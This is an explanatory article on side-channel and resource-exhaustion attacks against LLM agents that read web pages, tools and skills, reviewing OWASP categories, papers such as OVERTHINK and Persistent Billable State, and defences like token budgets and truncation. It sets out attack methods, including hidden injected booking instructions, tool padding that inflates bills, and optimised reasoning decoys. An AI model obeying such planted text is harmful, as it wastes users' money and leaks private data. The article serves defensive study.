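# Side-channel and resource-exhaustion attacks on LLM agents that read untrusted input

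## Agents, untrusted content and attacks that need no forbidden action

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates a continuation. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a web browser or a file search, reads the result and generates its next step, continuing until it has an answer. Much of what it reads comes from people who are neither its user nor its operator. This untrusted content includes web pages, incoming emails, shared documents and the results of third-party tools, and anyone who can write some of it can influence the agent.

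The best-known danger is that an attacker uses untrusted content to make the agent do something its operator forbids, such as sending a private file to a stranger. Two other kinds of attack can succeed even if the operator allows every step the agent takes. In a resource-exhaustion attack, the content leads the agent to use far more money, computation, time or context space than its task requires. In a side-channel attack, someone observes a property of the agent's work, such as its timing or the number of its requests, and infers private information from it.

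### One run, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare the cancellation terms of hotels in Lyon for a trip that is already in her calendar. The software around the model, usually called the harness, combines the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into a single text and sends it to the model. The model generates a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a request to read the calendar for June. The model cannot open the calendar itself, so the harness carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text back. The model then generates a second call, a web search for hotels near the address in the calendar entry. The harness adds the search results to the text too, then the first hotel's page, then the second's. The run ends when the model answers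 the user instead of generating another tool call, or when the harness stops it.

In an issue brief on agent security, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides the agent similarly into models, system guardrails and architecture choices, harnesses, and tools. The division matters because a limit in the harness applies whatever the model generates, even if the model ignores its instructions.

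The harness sends the model a single stream of text, so "instructions and data share one channel, the context window," as Jason Soroko of Sectigo told the security company ReversingLabs in an interview. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers remedied with parameterized queries. These send the command and the user's value separately, so the database never runs the value as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and Soroko concludes that countermeasures can make a successful attack less likely but not impossible.

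### Tokens and the bill

Models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A thousand tokens is roughly 750 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output combined. Providers commonly charge per token, and more for output than for input. Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens as they work through a problem before answering. Providers usually bill these as output and often hide them, so a user may pay for several thousand tokens to get a fifty-token answer.

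The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the accumulated text each time, and the cost of a run grows faster than the number of steps. SC Media, a security news outlet, quotes an example from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, in which one turn costs about $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100. If the cost rises evenly in between, the hundred turns cost about $25 in total. No single request trips a rate limit, which caps how many requests a customer may send in a given time, but many such sessions together cost hundreds of dollars.

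Tokens are only part of the expense. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off extended reasoning, repeated model calls, queries to outside services, code execution and new cloud workloads, and that the agent may retry a failed step repeatedly. He put the total at dozens or hundreds of operations per user request. Each operation costs money, and an attack that harms the victim by running up their bill is called "denial of wallet", after "denial of service", in which the attacker makes a system unusable.

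### One web page, three attacks

Now suppose that an attacker runs one of the hotels in the search results and can put anything on its page.

The attacker might add a sentence in white letters on a white background that tells any AI agent to book the most expensive suite without asking. The harness copies the page into the context, the model treats the sentence as if it came from the user, and it generates a booking call. This is indirect prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports a definition of prompt injection as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. It is indirect when the attacker plants the instructions in something the agent will read and never addresses the agent directly.

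Security engineers traditionally sort damage into breaches of integrity, availability and confidentiality. Integrity means that data stay correct and a system does what it should. Availability means that the system remains usable for those who need it, and confidentiality means that private information stays with those entitled to it. The booking is a breach of integrity because the agent made a purchase when the user had asked for a comparison. A defender can detect the sentence, since instructions to a machine are odd on a hotel's page, and the harness can hold back any booking until the user confirms it.

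Without that sentence, the page could instead end in a long list of links to related offers and updated terms, each leading to a page with another list. The user wants cancellation terms compared, so reading terms is the agent's job. It opens forty pages, then two hundred. It may well return the right answer, and a checker who looked only at the answer would find nothing wrong. The attack harms availability because the agent has used up money, time and context space the user needed for other things. On a shared service, it may also have slowed down other people's work.

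SC Media reported that Forcepoint, a security company, simulated an attack of this kind. A research assistant with no recursion limit or call budget read a source that kept supplying new subtopics, and it made 500 tool calls at a cost of $10. An agent with a call budget, a limit on how deep it could follow subtopics and an automatic stop made one call and spent $0.02. Forcepoint chose the ceiling of 500 calls and the price of two cents per call for the demonstration, and it used a simulated lookup in place of a live website. An amplification factor is resource use under attack divided by resource use on the same task without the attack. It can't be calculated from these two runs, despite the 500-fold difference between them, because a safeguard cut the second one short. The simulation does show that an agent can keep following such a source until something outside the model stops it. Jyotika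 Singh, the Forcepoint researcher behind the simulation, said that with no cap the bill could be orders of magnitude higher.

A third page offers the cancellation terms under three links, one for business travellers, one for tourists and one for patients of the nearby hospital. The user's calendar shows that the trip is for a course of treatment. The agent has that entry in its context, so it sensibly opens the link for patients, and the hotel's web server records the request. This gives the attacker a good clue to the user's health, although the agent sent the calendar to nobody. The attack breaches confidentiality through a side channel, the agent's choice of link, and needs neither hidden orders nor an endless list.

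The three headings overlap more than the hotel example suggests. An agent that reads two hundred pages has arguably already lost its integrity, since no user would want that. Attackers can also combine the methods. An injected instruction can order the agent to waste effort, or to make requests in a pattern that encodes a secret, which turns the side channel into a covert channel. The important point for a defender is that injection is only one way to cause harms such as a drained budget or a leaked diagnosis. A filter that removed every planted instruction from the web would still leave the list of links and the hospital link in place.

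### Four places to attack from

The hotel's owner both writes the page and reads the server's log, which gives her more access than most attackers have. The table lists four attacker positions. A skill, in the second row, is a package of instructions, sometimes with program code, that a user installs so that an agent can handle a certain kind of task.

| Position | What the attacker controls | What the attacker sees |
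|---|---|---|
| Author of a page or document | The text, links and media that enter the context | On the attacker's own site, which pages the agent requests, when and how often. In a comment or file on someone else's platform, usually nothing |
| Operator of a tool or skill | The description that the model reads before it picks a tool. For a remote tool, also the results, their length and their delay | For a remote tool, every input that the agent passes to it, and the order and timing of the calls. For a skill that only supplies text, often nothing |
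| Another customer on the same model server | Their own requests, and through these part of the server's load and of what its caches hold | The delay of their own answers, which can depend on what other customers have just sent |
| Observer of the network | Nothing, if they only listen | The size, timing and direction of encrypted packets, and the addresses at either end |

The page's author and the tool's operator can both exhaust resources, but the operator has more opportunities to do so. An agent may read a page only once, but it calls a tool whenever the task requires it, and the operator can give it more work on each call. Both can also learn from the agent's requests if those requests reach a machine they control.

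Attackers in the other two positions mainly observe. A fellow customer may be able to exploit the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. An unusually quick first token suggests that somebody else has recently sent the same text. Search indexes shared by several customers can leak information in a similar way. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, one customer may be able to infer information about another's documents even when authentication controls are in place. A network observer, such as an internet provider or whoever runs a café's wireless network, cannot read encrypted traffic but can measure it. An attacker can also combine positions, for example by planting a page with chosen content and watching the victim's connection to see how the traffic changes.

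None of these attackers has to send the victim's agent a request, unlike the attackers that much of the published guidance addressed until recently.

### How OWASP classifies the problem

OWASP's list of the ten most serious risks to LLM applications is a common reference for companies that buy or audit such software. Its entry on the cost problem, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, describes an application that lets users conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences, an inference being one use of the model to generate output. The results include denial of service, financial loss and theft of the model by copying its behaviour. In all six example scenarios the attacker deals with the application directly, for example by flooding it with requests or sending it an enormous input. The entry also covers side-channel attacks, but only those that target the model's own weights and architecture.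 It is therefore a poor fit for a page that drains somebody else's agent, and it doesn't cover a page that lets an attacker learn about a user's illness.

OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its list on August 3, 2026. Coker reported that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in this edition. That is still lower than in 2023 if the category is traced back to "model denial of service", which ranked fourth that year, as Respan (2026), a company that sells testing for LLM applications, does.

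The entry's content changed along with its rank. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes a shift from denial of service to cost asymmetry, in which attackers trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves." The attack methods now include manipulated workflows as well as crafted prompts and stolen credentials. Forcepoint took its scenario of the ever-growing research task from this edition, so the category now covers planted content. OWASP also calls for limits on tokens and spending, because a limit on the number of requests does little against a few very expensive ones.

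Side channels that expose users' data fall under a separate entry, sensitive information disclosure, which ranks second in the 2026 list and, according to Respan, includes leaks through timing, token length and cache behaviour. OWASP also keeps a separate list for agents. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that the LLM list covers the model as a component of an application, and that the risk moves to the Agentic Top 10 once the model has tools and memory and its own actions have consequences. An operator looking up the attacks on the hotel search therefore has to consult two entries in the LLM list and then the agentic list.

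Unbounded consumption's sixth place mostly reflects experts' concern and does not measure how often such attacks occur. Practitioners' votes made up 75% of the ranking, and data from 6,639 recorded incidents made up the other 25%. Help Net Security attributes the category's rise to practitioners now taking resource and cost exhaustion more seriously. Votes and incident data can differ widely. Prompt injection ranks first, but Coker notes that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the same incident counts cannot confirm it, because a rare attack and a well-defended one would both leave few records.

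The rank of unbounded consumption is even harder to interpret because the category includes stolen access keys and model copying, neither of which needs planted content. Incident databases may also miss many cases. The SC Media report quotes a blog post in which Singh points out that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance departments rarely review prompts. An attack that only raises an agent's running costs could therefore easily be mistaken for heavy legitimate use. At the time of that report, Forcepoint had not yet seen a real-world example of the attack it had simulated.

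## How an agent run uses up tokens, and how planted text multiplies the bill

Because the harness resends the whole context on every turn, the cost of a piece of text depends on how long it stays there as well as on its length. Suppose the first call contains c tokens, covering the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Each turn then adds g tokens, made up of the model's tool call and the result. Turn 1 sends c tokens, turn 2 sends c + g, and turn t sends c + g(t − 1). Over T turns, the total input is:

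Tc + gT(T − 1)/2

The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so doubling the length of a run slightly more than quadruples it. With c = 5,000, g = 1,000 and T = 20, the total is 100,000 + 190,000 = 290,000 input tokens, although the last call contains only 24,000. Measurements of real agents are consistent with this. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 software-repair tasks, running each task four times per model. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-turn chat about code, mostly because they repeatedly fed the same context to the model.

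Suppose that the tool result in turn k includes p tokens planted by an attacker. The model reads them in every turn from k + 1 to T, which adds p(T − k) input tokens. If 30,000 planted tokens arrive in turn 3 of the example, the model reads them 17 times, which adds 510,000 tokens. The total rises to 800,000, an amplification factor of about 2.8. The number of turns hasn't changed, and the planted text needn't contain any instruction. Its size isn't suspicious either, since Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a large documentation page at about 25,000 tokens and a research paper in PDF at about 125,000.

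### The same run with caching

Most providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if their KV cache still holds it from a recent call. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 per million tokens written to a five-minute cache, and $0.20 per million tokens read from that cache. OpenAI charges $2, $2.50 and $0.20 for GPT-6 Sol.

With caching, the harness pays the write price when a token first enters the context and the read price on every later turn. The ordinary run writes 24,000 tokens and reads 266,000. The attacked run writes 54,000 and reads 746,000. At list prices from autumn 2026, the input costs are:

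| Model | Ordinary run | With 30,000 planted tokens | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, no caching | $1.16 | $3.20 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, caching | $0.17 | $0.42 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no caching | $0.58 | $1.60 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol, caching | $0.11 | $0.28 | 2.5 |

Caching cuts the cost of an attacked Opus run by 87%. The factor by which planted text multiplies the bill falls much less, because the planted text gets the same discount as everything else. Output tokens lower the factor further by adding the same cost to runs with and without planted text. If the model generates 200 tokens a turn, at $20 per million, each Opus run costs another 8 cents, and the cached factor drops to about 2.0.

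An attacker could also exploit pricing thresholds. If a remote tool takes six minutes to reply, the five-minute cache expires, and the next call must rewrite the whole context at $5 per million tokens. If this happened on every turn, the ordinary Opus run would cost $1.45 instead of $0.17, even with no planted tokens. A one-hour cache prevents this but costs $8 per million tokens written. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, so adding 15,000 planted tokens to an uncached 90,000-token prompt raises its cost nearly sixfold, from $0.009 to about $0.053. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model's input and cache rates double for prompts above 272,000 tokens.

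### One large result or many small ones

The formula describes two attacks, which *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists separately as large tool output amplification and persistent context amplification. In the first, the attacker returns one oversized result, such as a huge page or a file full of repetition. This works best early in a run. The 30,000 tokens add 510,000 if they arrive in turn 3 but only 60,000 if they arrive in turn 18. A harness can stop this attack fairly easily by refusing or shortening any result above a set length.

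The second attack uses smaller texts that persist and accumulate. If every result carries q extra tokens, growth per turn becomes g + q and the run uses qT(T − 1)/2 more tokens. In the example, 2,700 extra tokens per turn, about the size of an average web page, add 513,000 tokens to the run. This is slightly more than the single large result adds, and no individual result looks unusual. However, the attacker must reach the agent on every turn, which is easy for the operator of a frequently used tool and harder for the author of one page.

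An operator may struggle to recognise either attack from the bill. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases used 30 times as many tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a much narrower spread of 1.34 times when an agent repeats an identical task specification. A 2.8-fold increase would therefore stand out if the operator had a good record of the same task, but a single expensive run is weak evidence of an attack. Bai and colleagues also examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 more closely and found that sudden jumps in cost came from turns that added new material to the context, such as when the agent opened a file or ran tests. A large planted result would cause the same kind of jump.

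### Persistent Billable State

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the accumulating attack on live models in *Persistent Billable State*. The title refers to tool output that the harness keeps and the provider charges for again on later calls. The attacker controls one remote tool that the agent is already allowed to use, for instance through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the victim's computer.

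Each session began with a request of only two to ten tokens. The tool then returned correctly formatted, plausible results that contained padding and a reason to continue. In one example, a document search reported 200 partial matches and pointed to the next page. The simplest attack repeated this with padding of constant size. Others changed the format of the padding, spread the chain of calls over several tools, or started small and grew. One asked for long written answers because output tokens are priced higher than input tokens, and another adjusted its size to stay below an estimate of the victim's limit. The main dataset has 243 sessions on six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.3-70B, Nemotron-120B and Qwen-3-235B.

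Zhang and colleagues report a "cost amplification factor" as high as 14,293, which they calculate by dividing a session's total input by the input of its first call. Their measure differs from the amplification factor used so far, and it gives any long session a high score. The ordinary 20-turn run above would score 58, and the attacked one 160. The paper's harmless sessions had median scores of 24 to 55 on five of the six families. On Mistral-Large, which produced the 14,293 figure, the median was about 4,337 for the simplest attack and 24 for harmless sessions. The ratio of roughly 180 is still very large, but it combines the effects of padding and extra turns.

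In a smaller experiment that separates the two, Zhang and colleagues had attacked and harmless sessions complete the same task in four turns with four tool calls. With caching taken into account, the simplest attack cost 1.25 times as much as the harmless version on one provider and 1.31 times as much on the other. The model can reread a planted result at most three times in four turns, so the formula predicts a small effect. The very large scores come mainly from longer sessions. On Llama-3.3-70B, all nine sessions under the simplest attack ended within two turns and averaged a score of 23, while the attack that started small averaged 386.

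Among the 69 attacked sessions for which the researchers had prices, the median cost was $0.72 and the highest was $3.40. None of the nine harmless sessions cost more than $0.025. These sums matter more to an operator running thousands of sessions a day than to one person with one agent. The models tested are older than those in the price lists above, and the records of the main sessions omit the maximum number of turns, which strongly affects the result. Zhang and colleagues withheld their code and data to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot yet rerun the tests.

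Their proposed defence acts just before the harness puts a tool result into the next call. It consists of four limits:

- a ceiling on tokens, set in the middle configuration at 20,000 per turn and 50,000 per session
- an alarm for sudden growth, which stops a session if the prompt grows by more than 10,000 tokens in one turn, or by more than 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first prompt
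- a cap on tool calls, at 15 in total and five turns in a row
- a spending limit of $0.10

The limits stopped all 41 recorded multi-turn attacks when the researchers replayed them, but fixed limits can also stop long legitimate tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest releasing more money only after software outside the model confirms that the task has passed a milestone, without relying on claims of progress from the model or the tool.

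They also searched 3,830 public code repositories of MCP servers and related software for such limits, and found signs of at least one in 71. None had all four kinds. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it may appear, because the search covered mostly tools, and they argue that the limits belong in the harness.

### Time, memory and who pays

Money is the easiest loss to count, but planted text uses up other resources too, and different people bear the cost.

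| Resource | What planted text does | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Adds input to every later call | Whoever holds the account with the model provider, usually the application's operator, sometimes the user |
| Time | Gives the model more to process before it can generate the next step | The user who is waiting |
| GPU memory | Enlarges the KV cache that the server holds while it answers | The provider and, when memory runs short, its other customers |
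| Rate limits | Uses up the tokens an account may send per minute | The operator and every user who shares the account |
| Context space | Leaves less room for the task, so that the harness must trim earlier or stop | The user |

A server needs KV cache entries for every token in the context while it generates an answer, so a long context takes up memory that could have served several short ones. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study, which reported that attacks took up 35–74% of the GPU memory set aside for the KV cache and used 100 to 560 times the normal energy.

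Who loses money depends on the contract. If the user supplies their own account key, the user pays for the tokens that planted text uses up. If an operator sells the agent for a fixed monthly fee, the operator pays, and the user may only notice that the agent is slow or has reached its usage limit. A provider that charges per token is paid for the wasted work, but one that sells a flat subscription bears the cost. Bai and colleagues argue that subscriptions suit chatbots because typical users consume a predictable amount, and that this assumption fails for agents. With usage-based pricing, users learn the cost only at the end and pay even if the run fails. The agent can't reliably warn them in advance either. The models' predictions of their own token use were consistently too low and correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best.

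Zhang and colleagues conclude that the host, their word for the harness, should control what stays in the context. The tool's operator supplies the text and the provider meters it, but only the host has access to both the task and the budget and can hold back the next call. This seems right for an application with a single operator. It is less clear who should set the budget when a user connects a third party's tool to an agent on a flat-rate plan, because the user chose the tool but someone else pays.

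### Cutting the context down

A harness can also reduce token use by keeping less text. The simplest method is truncation, which cuts a long result to a fixed length when it arrives. Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages has a setting for this. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the 30,000 planted tokens in the example would add 85,000 tokens to the run instead of 510,000. But truncation may remove something the task needs. If a hotel puts its cancellation terms at the bottom of a long page, the agent never sees them, and an attacker could cause this by placing padding before the terms.

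The other methods work on older results. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared two of them on software-repair tasks, where tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. One replaced every tool result older than ten turns with a short placeholder but kept the model's own reasoning and actions. The other had a model summarise 21 turns at a time and kept the latest ten in full. In four of five set-ups, both methods cut the cost per task by between 41% and 57%. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, for example, the cost fell from $1.29 to $0.61 with placeholders and $0.64 with summaries, and the agent solved slightly more tasks than it did with the full history. Removing text sometimes helps because a long context can make a model worse at finding what matters.

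Trimming the context doesn't always help. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode, the share of solved tasks fell from 40.4% to 36.4% with placeholders and to 31.4% with summaries. Producing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost, and summaries lengthened runs by as much as 15%. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide the signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. The right number of turns to keep also varied between harnesses. When they moved the placeholder method to OpenHands, performance dropped sharply with a window of ten turns and recovered with a window of 58. A 58-turn window would have kept the planted text in the context for the whole of the 20-turn example.

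Dropping earlier results may do little harm in software repair, since an agent can usually open a file again. Zhang and colleagues built tasks in which each step revealed a record that the agent needed later. When the harness dropped earlier results, the agent completed only two of twelve tasks on each of two providers. When ordinary code reduced each result to its key facts, without another model call, the agent completed ten on one provider and eleven on the other. In a companion set of tasks, where later results repeated the earlier facts, keeping every result in full cost 21% to 30% more than compressing them this way. Such compression requires knowing in advance which facts matter, which is easier for a database record than for an arbitrary web page.

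Trimming can also cancel the caching discount. A cache matches a prompt only up to the first difference, so if the harness replaces an old result, the provider must reprocess everything after it. In turn 20 of the example, reading the 23,000 older tokens from the Opus cache costs about half a cent. If the harness replaces one result from eleven turns back, it pays full price for the latest 10,000 tokens, which is four to five cents. At these prices, a harness that drops one old result every turn could spend more than one that keeps everything. A harness does better to shorten results before they enter the context, and to clear out old ones rarely and in large batches.

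## Planted problems that make a model reason too long

A planted problem of a few hundred tokens can raise the bill by making the model write more, whereas padding raises it by giving the model more to read. The hotel's page might contain a long but solvable puzzle next to its cancellation terms, and a reason why an assistant should solve it first. The agent works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then reports the terms correctly.

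### The most that one call can cost

A model generates its output one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text the model has read and written so far. The model stops reasoning when it generates an end-of-reasoning marker, so the length of its reasoning depends on that text too. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the fact that the model's own interpretation of its input determines how long it reasons. In an agent, that input combines the user's question with the hotel's page.

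The provider or the harness does limit the output of each call. If that limit is M tokens, covering reasoning and answer together, and the input is I tokens, the call costs at most:

(input price × I) + (output price × M)

The last call of the 20-turn run above contains 24,000 input tokens. If M is 32,000, then at Claude Opus 5.5's list prices without caching, that call costs about $0.10 when it generates 200 tokens and about $0.74 when it runs to the limit, a factor of 7.4. With caching, the costs are about $0.014 and $0.65, a factor of 48. The factor is much larger with caching because caching discounts only input, while the attack increases output. A run also needs its own budget, because M limits only one call and twenty calls that each ran to the limit would cost nearly $13 in output.

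Attacks that make a model do excess work are older than reasoning models. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs that make a neural network do as much work as possible. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that these inputs raised energy use and delay by up to 6,000 times in real translation services. Engorgio (2025) searched for prompts that stop a language model from generating the token that ends its output, but the search required access to the model's internals. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes reasoning models as a large extension of this attack surface, because the amount of work they do varies over a much wider range.

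### How OverThink works

*OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by someone who can edit a page, file or email that an agent will read. The attacker can't change the user's question or see inside the model, but can send test queries to it or to a substitute. The attack aims to make the model generate far more reasoning tokens without changing its answer. Users seldom see the reasoning, but a wrong answer might make them look for a cause.

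The attacker first chooses a decoy, a problem that the model will solve needlessly. A problem's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to how long a model will reason about it. Across o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, Sudoku puzzles took 21,080 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model reasons longer when it can check many small steps and go back after a mistake. For decoys, they mostly used Markov decision processes, which took 14,932 tokens on average. In these problems, the solver calculates the value of each state of a system from sequences of moves and rewards.

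The attacker can then improve the decoy automatically. They give a second language model several decoys that worked well and use it to generate variants. They run each variant several times, since reasoning length differs between runs, and keep those with the highest average score.

The attack must also give the model a reason to solve the decoy. An early wording asked the model to solve it while investigating a fictional murder, but the model treated the request as inappropriate and relied on the story alone. Another decoy was so complicated that the model skipped most of the calculations and assumed a result. The successful version made a trivial detail of the answer, such as one extra word, depend on the decoy's solution. The answer can therefore stay correct, because the page still contains the facts and the solution affects almost nothing the user sees.

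Kumar and colleagues inserted two kinds of decoy. A generic decoy uses the same text on any page, so it takes little effort to spread but is easier to recognise. A tailored decoy refers to the page's subject and presents solving the problem as the way to get information the reader needs.

### What the tests found

The main experiment tested a generic decoy on nine models. It used 100 questions from FreshQA, with Wikipedia pages as the source, and 100 from SQuAD, which supplies short passages. The table gives average reasoning tokens for six of the models.

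| Model | FreshQA, without and with decoy | SQuAD, without and with decoy | FreshQA accuracy, without and with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 / 7,150 | 160 / 7,440 | 91% / 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 / 5,820 | 160 / 6,120 | 76% / 72% |
| GPT-5 | 560 / 3,610 | 150 / 2,940 | 84% / 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 / 3,190 | 220 / 4,450 | 89% / 87% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 / 1,710 | 140 / 2,870 | 78% / 83% |
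| Mistral's reasoning model | 1,050 / 3,600 | 260 / 3,490 | 60% / 60% |

The often-quoted 46-fold increase in reasoning tokens is o1's result on SQuAD. On FreshQA, o1's increase was only 13-fold, although it generated almost as many tokens under attack. The factors differ because o1 needed just 160 tokens for an ordinary SQuAD question. The absolute increase is a better measure of the added cost, because an agent that already reasons at length about its task would show a much smaller factor for the same number of extra tokens. About 330 planted tokens caused roughly 7,000 extra reasoning tokens, which would cost 14 cents at Opus 5.5's output price.

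The first version, from February 2025, reported a maximum increase of 18-fold on FreshQA. The current version reports 13-fold for the generic decoy in the large test, and higher factors for stronger variants in a smaller test of 50 questions. On GPT-5, automatic improvement raised the generic decoy's factor from 6.4 to 21.2. An improved, tailored decoy reached 27.7, or about 15,500 reasoning tokens. Accuracy remained at 86%, but the score for keeping to the user's question fell from 100% to 90%. On DeepSeek-R1 that score fell to 80%, so the strongest attacks are easier for a user to notice.

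Accuracy held up well on factual questions. On FreshQA it moved by no more than five points for any model, and the largest drop on SQuAD was Grok's, from 100% to 90%. Kumar and colleagues caution that models may have learned many of these facts in training and could answer without the page, so they also used 150 problems from MuSR, which include murder mysteries with clues spread through a long story. The largest increase in reasoning was twelvefold. On the murder mysteries, Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80% to 66% and o3-mini's from 60% to 50%, while Gemini 2.5's rose from 58% to 66%. If the 150 problems were split evenly among the three MuSR tasks, a 14-point change is seven answers, which could be chance. Still, the evidence that the attack preserves accuracy is stronger for looking up facts than for reasoning problems.

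A page's author usually doesn't know which model will read it, so it matters whether a decoy works on models other than the one it was developed on. Decoys developed on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than decoys developed on DeepSeek-R1 itself, which increased it 10.5-fold. Decoys developed on DeepSeek-R1 increased o1's reasoning 11.4-fold, so one page can evidently affect several models. The smaller o1-mini was a poor substitute for o1, with a factor of 2.9.

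### Images, coding agents and newer models

The image attack adds material to a picture for the model to interpret, such as labels in less common languages, an unusual art style or an irrelevant comparison. Kumar and colleagues asked simple questions about 15 ordinary and 15 altered pictures. Reasoning increased 1.5-fold on Claude Sonnet 5, 2.2-fold on GPT-5 and 2.7-fold on Kimi K2.6. The effects and the sample are small, and the visible answers also got longer. Some of the increase may be a reasonable response to pictures that contain more.

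For coding agents, decoys were planted in README files, program code and skills, with 30 poisoned samples of each. Decoys in skills had the largest effect on all three agents. Every generated program still passed its tests.

| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens, ordinary / poisoned skill | Other output tokens, ordinary / poisoned skill |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 / 795 | 2,657 / 9,929 |
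| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 / 622 | 2,495 / 10,545 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 / 9,175 | 182 / 389 |

The largest increase in reasoning is 12.7-fold, although the paper's abstract gives 17-fold. Counting only reasoning tokens understates the damage to Codex and Claude Code, which often wrote extra program files to solve the decoy. These files added about 7,000 to 8,000 tokens of ordinary output per task, so a harness that monitored only reasoning length would have missed most of this work. Decoys in README files and code had little effect on Claude Code, increasing its reasoning 1.4-fold and 1.1-fold, respectively.

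Newer models are not more resistant. Under attack, GPT-5 generated about 3,600 reasoning tokens, compared with 2,180 for o3-mini. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, generated 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Without an attack, GPT-5 and o3-mini used the same number of tokens on FreshQA, so a general tendency to reason longer doesn't explain GPT-5's higher count than o3-mini's under attack.

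*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) applies the same idea in physical space by placing text where a robot's vision-language model will see it. Text reliably slowed the robot only when it seemed to call for more reasoning, and the effect grew when several such elements appeared together. The attackers used signs of the slowdown in the first 32 output tokens to compare candidate texts with little computation. A defender who can read the output as the model generates it might be able to use the same signs to stop generation early.

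### Defences against decoys and what they cost

Kumar and colleagues tried Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard, three products that detect prompt injection or unsafe text. None flagged the generic decoy, a mathematics problem that doesn't look like an attempt to obtain forbidden content. The results were the same as with no defence.

Two tested defenses rewrote the context before the reasoning model read it. In filtering, GPT-4o kept only what seemed relevant to the user's question, while in paraphrasing, a model reworded everything. On MuSR, the reasoning model used 540 reasoning tokens without an attack and 3,710 with a generic decoy and no defense.

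| Defence | Generic decoy: tokens | Generic decoy: accuracy | Tailored decoy: tokens | Tailored decoy: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 3,030 | 0% | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 250 | 50% | 820 | 40% |

Accuracy without attack or defence was 60%. Against the generic decoy, filtering left the reasoning long and made the answers useless. The decoy is presented as essential to the question, so the filter may have kept it and removed the story. Against the tailored decoy, filtering eliminated the extra reasoning but also about half of the correct answers, because the attacker had woven the problem into facts that the model needed. Paraphrasing worked better, though it lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points and the tailored decoy still caused a 1.5-fold increase in reasoning.

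These accuracy figures are rough. The undefended model scored 100% under attack and 60% without one, which suggests that the test used very few questions or that the scoring was faulty. The paper also reports accuracy for filtering the tailored decoy as 40% in its text but 30% in its table. The test does show that a defence has to be judged on answer accuracy as well as token use. Both methods also require another model to process every untrusted page, and the reasoning token counts don't include this extra processing.

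Monitoring the reasoning itself should be more direct, since that is where the model solves the decoy. Kumar and colleagues propose using a smaller model or simple rules for this but did not test either. When the provider hides the reasoning from customers, the provider is best placed to monitor it. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) presents RADAR, a method that uses attention (the model's internal weighting of earlier text) to tell useful reflection from excessive reflection and repetition, and then intervenes. An operator who reaches the model only through a provider's interface normally can't see the attention values.

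### Attacks that need control of the prompt

Several attacks with equally impressive results assume that the attacker writes the whole prompt. Wang and colleagues split mathematics problems into premises and a question, then swapped, removed and added parts until the problems no longer made sense. A genetic algorithm kept the versions that produced the longest reasoning and the most signs of hesitation. It started from ten problems and ran for five generations, using about 60 queries per model.

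On the MATH benchmark, DeepSeek-R1's longest response was 467 tokens for ordinary problems and 12,206 for attacked ones, which gives the headline figure of a 26.1-fold increase. Its average length rose almost as much, from 355 to 8,817 tokens. The other three models' averages rose about fourfold on the same benchmark, and on the simpler SVAMP problems Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rose only from 455 to 594. In another comparison, the longest response was 32,768 tokens, exactly 2^15, so the model had probably reached its output limit M.

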